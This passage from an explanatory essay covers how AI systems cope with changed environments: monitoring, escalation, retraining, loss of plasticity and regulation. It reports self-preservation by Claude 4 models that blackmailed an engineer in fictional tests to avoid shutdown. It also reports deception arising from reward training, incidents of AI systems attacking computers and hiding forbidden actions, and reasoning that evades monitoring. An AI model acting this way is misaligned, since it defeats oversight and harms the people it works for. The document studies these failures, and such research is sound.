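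Developers can take a related precaution when they train a language model with a *reward model*, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends keeping the language model closer to its original behavior where the reward model's uncertainty is high, and letting it explore more where that uncertainty is low.

Inverse reward design makes a robot cautious about features that were missing from the designer's environment, or that always occurred together there. It does not help when a familiar feature no longer predicts what it used to. For example, a program that releases birds among green leaves, because the leaves indicate insects to eat, would be no more cautious after managers sprayed the forest and killed the insects, unless it could also observe the insects.

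### Noticing that something has changed

Monitoring inputs is fast because they are available as soon as the system receives them. But as the worked example showed, a harmful change can leave the inputs as they were. Monitoring outcomes can reveal such a change, though usually later and with more work.

Suppose a company checks 50 randomly chosen invoices a week by phoning the suppliers. If thieves start getting false invoices past its filter, so that 2% of the accepted invoices are false, the company has a 95% chance of finding at least one within three weeks. If only 0.2% are false, it needs 30 weeks for the same chance. If the false invoices are rare but very large, the company could lose a lot of money in that time, so it would do better to check every large invoice and only a sample of the small ones.

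Some outcomes take so long to appear that the system makes thousands more decisions in the meantime. Suppose a bank grants 1,000 one-year loans a month, of which 5% normally default, and a recession raises the default rate to 10%. If the bank waits for the first affected loans to run their full year, it will have granted 12,000 loans under its outdated lending rule.

The bank should also compare loans of the same age. If defaults are spread evenly over the year, about 12 of a normal month's loans default within three months, compared with about 25 in the recession. That difference is probably too large to be chance, and the bank can see it nine months earlier than if it waited for the full year. Looking only at loans that have ended wouldn't work, because after six months the only new loans to have ended are those that defaulted, so the default rate among them is 100% whatever the state of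 the economy.

Other outcomes never become known, such as whether the people the bank turned down would have repaid. To check a mail filter, an employee can read a random sample of blocked messages at little expense. Granting loans at random is more expensive, and withholding a treatment at random may be unethical.

When an outcome takes a long time to appear, using an earlier measure in its place can help, but that measure is another cue and can fail like any other. For the swallows in Québec, the number of insects in early May was a poor guide to how many there would be when the chicks needed them.

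Outcome monitoring also detects a problem only after something has gone wrong, so it makes sense to start where mistakes do little harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first used internally on a limited scale. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and added monitoring of its whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. A small deployment can't reveal problems that appear only when many people use a system, such as a queue of taxis waiting for help.

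Developers can also monitor what a model writes while it reasons, but this is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore works on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Such methods might show that a model noticed a change and ignored it, but they can't reveal that the insects have died if nothing the model observed depends on the insects.

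### Asking for help, or stopping

A system that detects an unfamiliar situation can hand the decision to a person. It should do so when the expected loss from deciding alone is greater than the cost of asking. The same kind of comparison sets an animal's threshold for fleeing. If a mistake costs $1,000 and a check by a reliable employee costs $10, the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%.

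That seems to favor asking very often, but when unfamiliar cases are rare, most checks can be false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar messages and 5% of familiar ones, and one message in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags nine or ten unfamiliar ones and about 500 familiar ones. At $10 a check, the company pays about $540 for each unfamiliar message the detector catches. If unfamiliar messages become ten times as common, that falls to about $60.

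The same detector can therefore be wasteful in a stable environment and worthwhile in a changing one. The company has to choose the detector's threshold before it knows which it will face. It also has to consider that employees may stop looking carefully when 49 alarms in 50 are false. Michigan's nurses had complained of too many sepsis alerts.

Asking people for help works badly when every copy of a system needs it at once, as the robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout. A company that plans its staffing around an average day will have too few people on a day when its whole fleet faces something new. It needs either spare staff or a fallback that doesn't depend on staff.

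Stopping is a good fallback only where it is safe. A filter can hold a suspicious message until morning, and a robot in a field can usually stand still. But a self-driving taxi that stops in an intersection blocks traffic, and Ariane 5's guidance units caused the disaster by shutting down. For systems like these, designers have to work out a different safe action in advance, such as pulling over or sending the last good estimate.

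Asking or stopping doesn't help if the system detects nothing unusual. A fake invoice from a stolen account may look more familiar than a genuine one from a new supplier, so a detector that flags unfamiliar messages could hold the genuine invoice and let the fake one through.

### Retraining, and losing the ability to learn

An outdated rule can be replaced by learning a new one, but it is hard to keep a neural network learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers who have substantial new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. Continuing to train the old network instead tends to give the new data too much or too little influence.

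Dohare and colleagues found that networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn at all, which they call *loss of plasticity*. Using labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, they trained a network to tell apart one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so any drop in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task, those trained with standard methods did little or no better than a much simpler linear network.

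A network that has lost plasticity does badly on new tasks, however many examples it gets. This differs from forgetting, which makes a network do badly on old tasks.

The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. With a standard learning method, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, the robot improved for about three million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Continued learning caused this collapse, so freezing the robot's weights at three million steps would have been better.

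Many units in the failing networks had become almost inactive, and others redundant. The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. This kept the networks learning in all of these tests, though the walking task also required a slight penalty on large weights. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random component of this kind. Their results don't quite establish that, because in the test with photographs the penalty on large weights was enough to keep accuracy improving over at least 5,000 tasks without any random resets.

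In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues offer a newer explanation of why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks. Training adjusts a network's weights by following the slope of the error. They find that before a network stops learning, the error surface has lost most of its meaningful curvature at the start of the new task, which leaves training with little to follow. They lacked the resources to test large language models.

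A network that can still learn may learn the wrong thing. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, points to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The study also warns that reward-based training can introduce deception and other unintended strategies. An engineer who retrains a model to use a redesigned website could therefore change how honest it is, and testing it on the website wouldn't reveal the change.

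A serious objection to updating a system every time its environment changes is that the new version has no track record, while the old one had a known weakness but behaved well elsewhere. The developer therefore has to repeat the old tests, add new ones, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

Repairing a known failure is becoming easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures in a model, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and used the scores to improve its next attempt. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's abilities, and they also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not used. They beat the methods of 28 experienced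 researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents needed a benchmark that measured the failure, so this approach can't be used on failures that no one has noticed.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

An agent that understands the purpose of a rule might notice when the rule stops serving that purpose. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after some Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats. This had been enough when people mainly chatted with the models, but not when the models acted on their own with software tools.

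The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it acted unethically in three such tests. The sizes are in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Further training | Size in tokens | Rate of unethical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
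| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations very similar to the test, had only a modest effect. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The advice examples used about 1/28 as much data as the largest set and worked just as well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and Claude only gave advice.

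The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of its behavior. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test can therefore do harm, because a low rate of misbehavior on the test becomes a poor guide to behavior in other situations.

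The quality of the answers in the advice examples evidently mattered more than the change of situation. To make these examples, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%, worse than after training on near-test refusals. Kutasov and colleagues think the important part is the explanation of why one action is better than another, but rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too.

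They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reward-based training. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the tools were useless for the task. That fits what happened when researchers moved the coin in a few CoinRun levels, since both kinds of training taught the agent not to rely on an incidental feature of its environment.

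Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly report that rewarding good conduct in realistic situations improved behavior outside the areas they had trained on, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to undo it. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings with one openly available model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training examples were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

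Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey gives a less encouraging assessment, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carried over to some distant tests, but they say their tests can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. Lindsey's account is a general judgment rather than an experiment, but it is more recent and comes from people who investigate such incidents. It probably deserves more weight in deciding how far to trust a model in an untried environment.

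Teaching a model the purpose of its behavior would solve only part of the problem, even if it worked perfectly. Like the doctor who hadn't heard about the resistant bacteria, a model with excellent values can lack a fact it needs. It will pay a false invoice if it has no way of knowing that someone stole the sender's password.

### Approval that depends on continued checking

A single approval before an AI system's release can't do much about later changes. The European Union's AI Act therefore also requires *post-market monitoring*. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. If organizations that use such a system have reason to think it has become dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

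These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for most of these systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. So there is no evidence yet of how well the duty to monitor works.

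A company that changes a medical device approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may need fresh approval, which discourages it from updating AI that has gone out of date. Under a 2022 law, the company can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. In its guidance, the FDA asks the company to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can later make those changes without new approval, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider planned and had assessed from the start.

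Rules about changes to a system don't apply when only its environment has changed. If a hospital's patients change but its software doesn't, the company that makes the software has made no modification for a regulator to review. Only monitoring can reveal the problem, and the outcomes are usually in the hospital's records, not the company's. Plans for future modifications also cover only what somebody foresaw. A company might plan to retrain its sepsis model every year on new patients, but a plan written in 2019 is unlikely to have covered a pandemic.

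An approval could instead list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. For a sepsis model, these might include the share of patients with a fever and the share of alerts that are correct. The hospital would then have to justify keeping the model on, whereas now the model stays on until someone makes the case for turning it off.

### How correcting AI differs from rescuing animals

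None of these studies compared their methods with the rescue of animals, so the comparison here is an inference. The first difference is that people can tell some AI systems what has changed. They can't explain to a turtle hatchling that the lights it is following come from a hotel, and even animals that learn well can't learn from a mistake that kills them. When Singh and colleagues told their models what had changed, the models regained most of the success they had lost. But the information has to be specific. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a notice that only mentioned an update helped very little.

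Within hours, a company can also withdraw or correct every copy of a system it controls, whereas black snakes took generations to adapt to cane toads, and conservationists have to train crocodiles one gorge at a time. The company can keep its old weights and restore them if an update goes wrong, but the butterflies at Schneider's Meadow had no saved copy of their lost preference for *Collinsia*. Neither remedy works for a model whose weights other people have downloaded, because its developer can't take those copies back.

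Identical copies of an AI system are easy to correct, but their main disadvantage is that they can all fail at once. Suppose 100 companies use 100 different fraud filters, each with an independent 1% chance of missing a new kind of fraud. On average one filter fails, and more than 99% of the time fewer than five do. If all the companies use the same filter, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all are. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared filter fails, no company has better results that would alert the others to the problem.

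Identical models also lack the resistant minority that makes evolutionary rescue possible, and repeating their mistake doesn't create one. But people can add this variation deliberately. A company could run a second filter from another developer on some of its mail and have an employee check the messages on which the two disagree. These disagreements would also give the company an early sign of change, without the wait for slow outcomes. The second filter has to rely on different evidence, though. If both developers trained their filters on similar mail, both filters may treat internal addresses as safe and let the thief's invoice through. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit failed along with the primary because both ran the same software.
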